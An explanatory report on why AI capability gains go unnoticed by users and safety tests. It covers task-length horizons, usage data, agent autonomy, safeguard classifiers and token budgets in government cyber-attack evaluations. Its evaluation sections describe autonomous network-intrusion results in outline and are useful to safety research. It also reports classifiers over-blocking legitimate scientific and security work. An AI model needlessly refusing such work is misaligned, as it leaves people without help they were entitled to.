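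The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall during a task. The fitted rate fell for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and concluded that agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

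How much worse is unclear. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. Most everyday requests are short, and people expect them to work nearly every time, so the curves differ most for everyday use and are a poor guide to how often a chatbot will get a simple request wrong.

A deeper problem, raised in Zhao's paper, is that a curve of this kind can't show whether the hazard falls *within* a task, because differences between tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half, whatever their length. It will complete 72% of one-hour tasks. If it had a single constant hazard rate, it would then complete 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The hazard seems to fall even though it is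 constant within every task. Zhao shows that METR's kind of curve is compatible even with a hazard that *rises* as the agent works.

Repeated runs suggest that tasks of the same length differ a great deal. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, and each attempt were independent.

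Random slips therefore can't be the whole explanation. If they were, GPT-5 would sometimes have succeeded by chance on the tasks it always failed. Often a model can't do a particular task and a better model can. This is closer to Willison's "invisible capability line" than to a steady fall in the error rate. The two models still look the same to a casual user, because both can already do the easy tasks.

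### Why training favours work that a computer can check

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. This works best when scoring is fast and reliable. A program can score millions of attempts at coding or maths problems by running tests on the code or comparing each answer with the known solution. But no program can check whether a letter to a grieving friend strikes the right tone, and it may take years to find out whether advice to change careers was good. For tasks like these, developers must rely on ratings from people, which are slow and inconsistent, or from other models. The model being trained can also learn to get higher ratings without giving better advice.

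Reinforcement learning has especially helped with long tasks. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in one turn when it answered directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason first, completed more than 100. Ord points out that a program could score all of METR's tasks, and he says reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Time horizons therefore measure progress on the kind of work that reinforcement learning improves most.

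Advice and everyday writing may have improved too, but there is little direct evidence of how much, partly because they are so hard to score. Even a real improvement may make little difference when the model lacks the information it needs, because a stronger model in the same chat window would lack it too. In 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why they hadn't taken over email, since most emails take far less than an hour to write. It went through emails that one of its researchers had received and found that a model usually couldn't answer them because it lacked information about his schedule, his preferences or his earlier discussions with the sender.

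Short tasks can hide differences between models even in programming, where training works well. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, and gave each model three attempts per task. Attempts typically took 5 to 10 minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57. Fable 5.1 cost about half as much to run as Fable 5, but a user who looked only at whether the code worked could not have told the three models apart.

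### Can people tell successive models apart?

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was worse. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, had people chat with both models and rate them without knowing which was which, so the models' reputations couldn't affect the ratings. Heiner's *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy* reports that 490 evaluators had 850 conversations and slightly preferred GPT-4o. They could tell the models apart mainly by manner, as GPT-4o was friendlier and more flattering, while GPT-5 was more professional and balanced.

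According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, people who posted their results from a public test were also split over which model they preferred. They had chosen to take part and to share their results, so the sample isn't representative. Both tests used versions of GPT-5 meant for quick conversation. The GPT-5 that could add up 2,176 numbers reasoned at length first, so the people who took these tests had no chance to see that ability.

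Scale AI runs Showdown, a ranking based on people's preferences in real chats, and was surprised by how GPT-5 did on it. It concluded that doing well on capability benchmarks doesn't translate directly into doing well in chat. It also noted that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 for uses such as coding and agents, which is consistent with progress being concentrated there.

Arena (2026), the largest blind comparison, is a website where anyone can type a request, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, and by 22 November it had collected more than 9 million votes for its text ranking. Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, was rated 1,502. Claude Opus 4.6, already available in February, was rated 1,503. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* puts the margin of error for top models at about 6 points, so the two are tied.

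The top models differ little when their ratings are converted into votes. On the standard scale for such ratings, a model with a lead of *d* points wins a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rating of 1,527 and would beat Fable 5.2 only 54% of the time, a difference that hardly anyone would notice from their own conversations.

Voters can recognise a large difference between models. In an earlier Arena snapshot, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b trailed Claude Fable 5 by 189 points, so voters would prefer Fable 5 about three times in four. Random voting alone therefore doesn't explain the tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6. But Arena measures which answer people like, and they may reward a pleasant style or miss a mistake. A tie means that voters liked both models' answers about equally. It doesn't measure how the two would do on a day's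 work.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. It cited a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had updated a code base of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic also had its models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game. Letting the model keep notes in files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. A company announcing a product will pick its most flattering examples, and neither of these shows how the lead changes with task length. Still, Anthropic's statement fits the Arena results well, since Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 were one point apart in the earlier snapshot.

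In a blind comparison from the same announcement, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. On Arena's scale, that preference rate would be a lead of about 240 points. The judges worked for the company, but they didn't know which model had written each hypothesis. Hypotheses are short, and no program can score them on the spot, so people can sometimes see a gain even when they judge short answers subjectively. The gain seems to have been visible here because the question was hard and the readers knew enough to recognise a better answer.

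## What keeps most people from seeing the strongest AI at work?

Few people give the strongest models the long, difficult jobs that would show what they can do. Most ask AI for things that older models already did well, and even programmers who use agents mostly give them short instructions. Large teams of agents are too expensive for most people, but one long run is fairly cheap, so price explains less than it seems to. In biology and computer security, safeguards would stop most people from seeing the strongest results even if they asked for them.

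### What people ask ChatGPT for

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates that roughly one in twelve of them pays. That probably overstates the share who chose to pay, because OpenAI's total of 100 million subscribers includes business plans, which employers buy. The February total of 50 million excluded those plans, so the number of paying users may not have doubled.

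OpenAI also publishes data on what people use ChatGPT for, based on a sample of a million messages a month that a language model sorts by topic. Rijo (2026) reviews the latest release in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. One topic, "practical guidance", covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
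|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

In September, only about one message in 22 asked for help with programming, maths or data, where models have improved most. But the sample leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026). Many programmers who pasted code into ChatGPT in 2024 have presumably moved to agents, so their work no longer appears in the data. ChatGPT has also gained many users, so the number of these requests could have risen even as their share fell.

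In these figures, a message that starts an hour of work counts the same as a question about a recipe, so they don't measure how often people ask for a long job. They do show that people usually ask about subjects where a long job seldom comes up.

People try more kinds of task with practice, but they can go from recipes to translation to making pictures without ever giving the model more than a minute's work. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users who had signed up six months earlier were sending 50% more messages a day than at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second number is cumulative, so it rises even when someone tries a new kind of task once and gives up.

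### How long people let an agent run

Even programmers who use Claude Code instead of a chat window still mostly ask for short tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures the length of each *turn*, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

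The very longest turns did get longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then slipped to about 42. Anthropic guesses that newcomers pulled it down, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people had gone back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. If these turns were spread evenly, someone who typed 50 instructions a day would see one about every 20 days. But long turns almost certainly cluster among a few ambitious users, so many people would never see one.

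A programmer can spend a week on one project in hundreds of short turns, so short turns don't always mean small jobs. Often the agent itself stops. When Claude did so, the most common reason (35% of cases) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. When people interrupted it, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these stops are useful, because an agent that guesses wrong and keeps going can waste an hour of work.

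Settings are one obstacle. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which makes it awkward for newcomers to leave alone. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which suggests that they were watching the agent and stepping in when it went wrong.

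Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a *deployment overhang*. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each release, so users may have been gradually learning to trust models they already had. The other piece of evidence is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

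Both findings have other possible explanations. Anthropic says the smooth trend could also come from improvements to the harness or a changing mix of users. Claude also improved between August and December, so Anthropic's staff may have interrupted it less because it made fewer mistakes. In that case, the autonomy they gave Claude was keeping up with its ability. A direct test would randomly assign some users to leave the agent alone for longer, then compare their results with those of other users.

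Anthropic also compares its 42-minute figure with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the task, while Anthropic measures how long the AI runs. A 42-minute turn might contain a week of human work, or it might be mostly waiting for a slow test. Turns can even get shorter as agents do more, because faster models and subagents finish the same work sooner.

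METR's agents also worked with nobody interrupting them and nothing at stake, and their five-hour horizon is the task length at which they fail half the time. Few people would hand over an afternoon's work at those odds, so someone who gives an agent much shorter jobs may be judging it correctly.

These measurements predate the Fable models, so the longest turns are probably longer now. These users averaged 20 hours a week in Claude Code, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Hardly anyone outside software has the same experience. In the February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for outside developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

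### What a heavy user noticed

Simon Willison uses coding agents every day and writes about nearly all of it. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he identifies the moments when he felt their abilities had jumped.

The first was November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released new GPT-5.1 models for Codex. Until then, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was generally right. He and many others experimented over the December holidays, and by January they were ready to use the agents for real work.

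The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. He now uses the term "Fable class" for models that can solve a problem by brute force if the user can define a goal and provide the tools. When he asked Fable 5 to fix a display glitch in a web browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots and its own logging server to find the fault. In November he gave Opus 5.5, and then Fable 5.2, access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they traced an annoying beep to within about 40 cm.

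The third, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and games. In August, Fable 5 had built him a game about a raccoon heist that looked fine but played badly. In October he told Opus 5.5 that a separate strategy game wasn't fun enough. The model spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. He was judging his own game, but the teams of agents in Anthropic's August experiment had produced only bad games.

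Someone who mostly asks for advice would have noticed none of this. A chatbot with no microphones can only suggest what might be beeping. Willison himself was slow to recognise some of it, and says Opus 4.5 was consequential "with hindsight". Two weeks after Fable 5.2 came out, he still couldn't decide whether it was another jump or an ordinary improvement, though he was getting a huge amount done with it. Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1.

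### Inside the laboratories

The heaviest users work for the developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Researchers presumably don't pay for this themselves, so they can try things that an outsider would not think worth the money.

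OpenAI also totalled the running time of all these agents, which by mid-August had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, with subagents included and many agents running at once. This doesn't mean that research output has tripled, because an hour of an agent's time may be worth far more than an hour of a person's, or nothing at all.

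People at OpenAI still decide what to research and which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. But some of the changes at OpenAI can't be seen from outside the company. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance has dropped, and one team has stopped holding them.

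Staff at AI labs also get new models first. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said it had let his team bring some plans forward by about six months. Sottiaux was promoting a product that had just gone on sale, but OpenAI really did have a stronger model than the one it was selling. Days later, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Around 10,000 agents had worked on the problem at once, using a model significantly more capable than Astra.

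Access alone does not explain the difference between these researchers and everyone else, so a subscription by itself would not turn an ordinary user into a heavy one. In January, the median OpenAI researcher already had generous access and knew the technology about as well as anyone, but still used agents only modestly. Most of the increase in use took eight months, during which both the models and people's habits changed.

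### What a large run costs

Anthropic's second Fermat run used a thousand agents and produced about 2 billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so an outsider would pay about $80,000 for the output alone. The first run produced 6 billion tokens with a model comparable to Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million, that output would cost $300,000.

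Input adds to the cost because an agent rereads its conversation at every step. New input costs $8 per million tokens, but text stored from an earlier step costs only $0.20. Suppose an agent has a stored conversation of 100,000 tokens and writes 500 more at each step. Rereading and writing would each cost 2 cents per step, so including input would double the second run's bill to about $160,000. Longer conversations or shorter steps would raise it further.

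Few people will ever spend $80,000 to see what AI can do, but the run cost that much mainly because it used a thousand agents, at $80 each. Epoch's 14-hour run with a single agent cost $251. Any company could pay that, and so could many households if they had a reason to. One agent usually does about as well as a team on the same budget, so price keeps people from seeing the most spectacular runs but not most of the gain. More often, people lack a job worth $251 and the knowledge to tell whether the result is any good.

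### Defaults and safeguards

People who pay for the best model don't always use it. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, subscribers had to select Fable 5 themselves in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, because the default was the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Fable 5 also used up more of a subscriber's usage limit, and how much it planned and checked its work depended on a separate effort setting. In November, Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday work.

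This is reasonable advice, since the difference would be hard to see on everyday work. But subscribers then try the strongest model only after deciding that a job is too hard for the usual one, and someone who has only seen the usual one may never think of such a job. Defaults can also expose people to more capable AI. In December, OpenAI began giving paying users worldwide an always-on agent called Dots, which may introduce agents to many people who would never have looked for one.

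Safeguards are harder to get around because users can't turn them off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone, and separate AI systems called *classifiers* check requests to it for signs of misuse. Many requests about cybersecurity are then sent to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and many about biology to Opus 5. Mythos has fewer restrictions, but it is available only to organisations that apply and are approved for work in security or the life sciences.

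The classifiers also catch harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, saying in June that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. In Cowork, a notice told users when this happened, but an innocent phrase could still leave them on the weaker model, Opus 4.8, until they started a new conversation. Anthropic has since updated the biology safeguards to reduce these false alarms.

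Anthropic's published scores show where the two versions differ. On a benchmark of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference. Anthropic lists only Mythos scores for rediscovering known security flaws (89.6%) and designing proteins that bind to a chosen target (85.1%). A Fable subscriber can't check these scores. If the subscriber asks for help with an attack and gets a weak answer from Opus 4.8, that answer isn't evidence of what the stronger model can do.

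Ordinary users are therefore least able to observe the most dangerous abilities. This is deliberate, and it's hard to see an alternative, because anyone who can try out an ability can also misuse it. The public has to rely on the developer, approved organisations and governments to report what the models can do, and they have reported some of it. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it said the model was too dangerous to release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and people who had never used an agent could learn that from the news.

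The safeguards cover only certain subjects, so any subscriber with a hard enough task can still see Fable's ability to work alone for days. That ability would be as useful in a cyberattack as in a software project.

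## Do safety tests miss the same gains?

Some safety tests miss these gains for much the same reason casual users do. Testers usually limit how many tokens, steps, hours or dollars an agent may use on each task, which keeps tests affordable and makes models easier to compare. But an agent that runs out of tokens halfway to a solution gets the same score as one that made no progress. In computer security, raising these limits has turned many such failures into successes. The effect is smaller in some other fields. The main study of it did not cover biological weapons, so it can't show how much tests for them miss.

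### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

The longer a task would take a person, the more tokens an agent generally needs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. In July, its *More compute, more capability* compared how long 289 software and security tasks would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to time, though individual tasks varied a lot. AISI adds that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. Those figures are a loose guide at best, because they imply that a task 60 times as long needs about 1,000 times as many tokens.

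Suppose an agent needs 1.5 million tokens for each hour of human work and a test allows 2.5 million per task. The agent can finish tasks that would take a human up to about 1 hour 40 minutes. It will fail every longer one, however capable it is, because the test stops it before it can finish. The test therefore misses any gains on longer tasks, just as casual users miss them by never asking for a long job.

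Limits of this size are common. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) based its limits on what it calls the usual practice of allowing about $3 per challenge.

A tight time limit can also make a slow harness look like a weak model. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) tested OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at the command line. Under the normal time limit, the models scored much higher in Codex than in another harness, Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the difference disappeared.

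### Capability curves

A *capability curve* plots a model's success rate against the test-time compute it may use. Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of runs with a large token budget. They record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, then count how many runs would have succeeded under each smaller limit. If 40 of 100 runs succeed within a million tokens and 55 within ten million, the curve rises from 40% to 55% between those limits, and a test limited to a million tokens would have reported only 40%. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the final score is a lower bound, because more tokens would probably have produced more successes.

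*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's summary, drew these curves for seven benchmarks. Five were run on three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but was told whether each answer was right in only half the attempts. For the other two, both security benchmarks, the paper reused AISI's earlier results from ten models on one and five on the other, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

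The table shows how much the five main benchmarks gained when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
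| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains should be read with caution. The FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they weren't. An attempt also counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later gave a different one. Someone asking for expert advice has no one to tell them which answer is right, but an attacker can usually tell whether an attack on a computer has worked.

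Scores on Terminal-Bench rose little partly because its token budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the end. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had much less room to rise. When models received feedback there, 69% of attempts succeeded and 31% ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. Only 0.3% ran out of tokens, compared with 13% on Terminal-Bench. AISI's summary reports a much larger gain for the two software benchmarks, about 25%, because it starts from one million tokens. Testers who already allow the largest usual budgets would see a far smaller gain.

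On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools and nothing to check their advice against, and AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. But ten short attempts produced a good answer in 78% of cases, compared with 50% for one long attempt with the same total budget, though someone would still have to pick out the good answer.

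Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A fixed budget can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of its predecessor's, which makes progress look slower than it is. But AISI says newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so a test with few tasks could miss or exaggerate an improvement at any budget.

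Readers often can't tell what limit a test used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported benchmark results, including developers' own documents and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 didn't state a token limit and 57 didn't state a cost limit.

### What larger budgets reveal in security tests

The evidence is strongest in security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests AISI ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security skills. Before November 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed results, because agents lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, they succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate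 at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a dangerous capability threshold.

Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, puts more emphasis on these diminishing returns. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that performance eventually stops improving. That must be true of some tasks, as HealthBench shows, but all ten models tested on AISI's set of short security tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. MIRI's graph also pools runs from many models, so it can't show where any one model would stop improving.

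Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gave ten models the same ten security challenges and found that those using more tokens did not reliably do better. Average use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run. A weak model can use many tokens without making progress, so the result is compatible with AISI's finding that the *same* model does better when it has more tokens.

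Larger budgets had an even bigger effect on time horizons. AISI estimates that frontier models' 80% horizon on security tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months on the original trend, they would double in under three months on the steeper one.

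The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the longest task in its security suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and experts estimated the length of most tasks without timing anyone.

AISI has a good reason to keep the 2.5-million limit in its regular measurements. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. *CT0* (2026), which presents an AI model for security work, sets a stricter limit of one attempt and five steps per task to make its comparisons fair. It warns that a score published without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model", but accepts results from larger budgets as legitimate upper bounds for judging risk.

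Big improvements can eventually show up even under a low token limit. In May, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens. That is much better than a two-hour horizon suggests, so the two-hour figure presumably describes the trend across models, not the best model. For tasks like these, a low limit delays the discovery of an ability, which still matters if people can already use that ability with more tokens.

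### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model in AISI's tests completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under the limit AISI uses for its regular measurements, which is one-twelfth of that.

With up to 100 million tokens, the newer of two versions of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other exercise, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had tested an earlier version before the model's announcement, so a safety test can become out of date without a new model appearing. More tokens did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress in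 The Last Ones well short of the end, apparently because it was not capable of the remaining steps.

Nobody defended the network in either exercise, and both began with the attacker already inside. AISI has since built a harder exercise, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The improvement seems to come from better models, not just from longer runs.

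Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. The model's security safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave it a head start. The result is good evidence of what the model can do on its own in a realistic simulation, but much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do with it to a real company.

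### Tests that run for days

Programming tests have raised budgets much further. Epoch AI built the benchmark MirrorCode with METR to measure how large a software project AI can complete on its own. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* explains that many programming benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. But in the original MirrorCode study, agents could use 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, with no time limit. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

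The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its work against some of the tests, but others stay hidden. It succeeds only if its version passes every test. The 14-hour run by Claude Opus 4.7 described earlier came from this benchmark. The model's best attempts at that program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but counted as failures, so a score can miss an ability even when the budget is generous.

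Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 had an overall success rate of 56% in June, the highest at the time. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* adds that no model had completed any of the largest programs, although failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Higher budgets therefore also showed the limits of the models' abilities. The programs are public, so the models may have seen the original code in training, but they also rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, which would have stopped the 19-day run.

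Time limits matter in at least one test of AI research too. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write training tasks for another model, work that could help AI systems improve their successors. When the researchers gave the model Kimi K3 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The tasks had to be hard but not impossible for the other model, and 45 minutes was too little time for the agent to run that model on them and adjust their difficulty well.

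### Would a team of agents do better in these tests?

The closest published comparison seems to be *AgentXploit* (2026), which tested how well AI systems could find and confirm security flaws in the software behind AI agents. A system that divided the work between two agents succeeded in 59.3% of cases. A single Codex agent succeeded in 38.4% with its normal token limit and 46.3% with the same limit as the pair, so the higher limit explains more than a third of the difference. The rest may come from dividing the work, but the pair also had a harness built for this job, and the test can't separate the two effects. Anthropic's search for flaws with 45 agents, described earlier, had a similar problem, because the team searched more widely than the independent agents.

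Existing tests may also be too short to show what teams of agents add. Ajeya Cotra notes in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence) that METR's software suite had only 19 tasks of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She argues that longer projects are easier to divide. Different people can build different parts of an online shop, for example, while it makes no sense to have several people debug one failing test. Once agents can reliably do two weeks of work, teams of them might therefore keep making progress on projects of almost any size.

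Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could do without that understanding could itself take two months. But if she is even partly right, the largest benefits of teams will appear in projects lasting weeks or months, while AISI's exercise The Last Ones takes a person about 20 hours.

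### Could a real attacker afford these budgets?

The budgets that changed AISI's results were small in dollar terms. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's security runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs usually cost no more than $20, though a few approached $100. A safety test could exaggerate a danger if it gave an agent more compute than any likely attacker would buy, but almost anyone who wanted to attack a company could pay for these runs. The $3 limit common in security tests is harder to defend as an estimate of what an attacker can afford.

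The price of one run understates the cost of a successful attack, because most runs may fail. Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $200 on average. Cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for the agent to succeed often, falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who cared only about cost would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, but one determined to break into a particular target might spend far more.

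The objection is stronger for expensive tests. Anyone could afford a $10 run, but fewer people would spend $2,600 on one attempt that might fail, and a test that needed thousands of attempts would show only what a rich company or a government could do. AISI replies that the cost per token is falling, so abilities that are too expensive today may soon be cheap. In that case, an expensive test gives early warning of what ordinary users will be able to do later.

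Costs don't always fall from one model to the next, however. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same MirrorCode tasks, but GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5. McFadyen and colleagues measured token use on six benchmarks and found that on four of them, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. Security was one of the four, so the argument about falling costs is better supported there than in mathematics, where they found no clear change.

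The lack of active defences in these tests is probably less realistic than their budgets. A real company may have people watching its network, so every failed attempt risks alerting them, and a developer may block the attacker's account. AISI says it is adding active defences to future exercises. Even then, an attacker with $50 and a government with a large budget would face different limits, and a single score can't describe both. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) therefore measures agents' success at a range of costs, which shows what attackers with different budgets might achieve.

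## Do the gains hold outside tasks a computer can check?

The gains partly hold. Agents have become much better at the jobs that researchers at AI companies give them, but they finish far fewer of those jobs than you would expect from benchmark results. Their judgment has also improved, from a low starting point. It is less clear whether the extra work leads to better products or faster science.

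### What a checker hides

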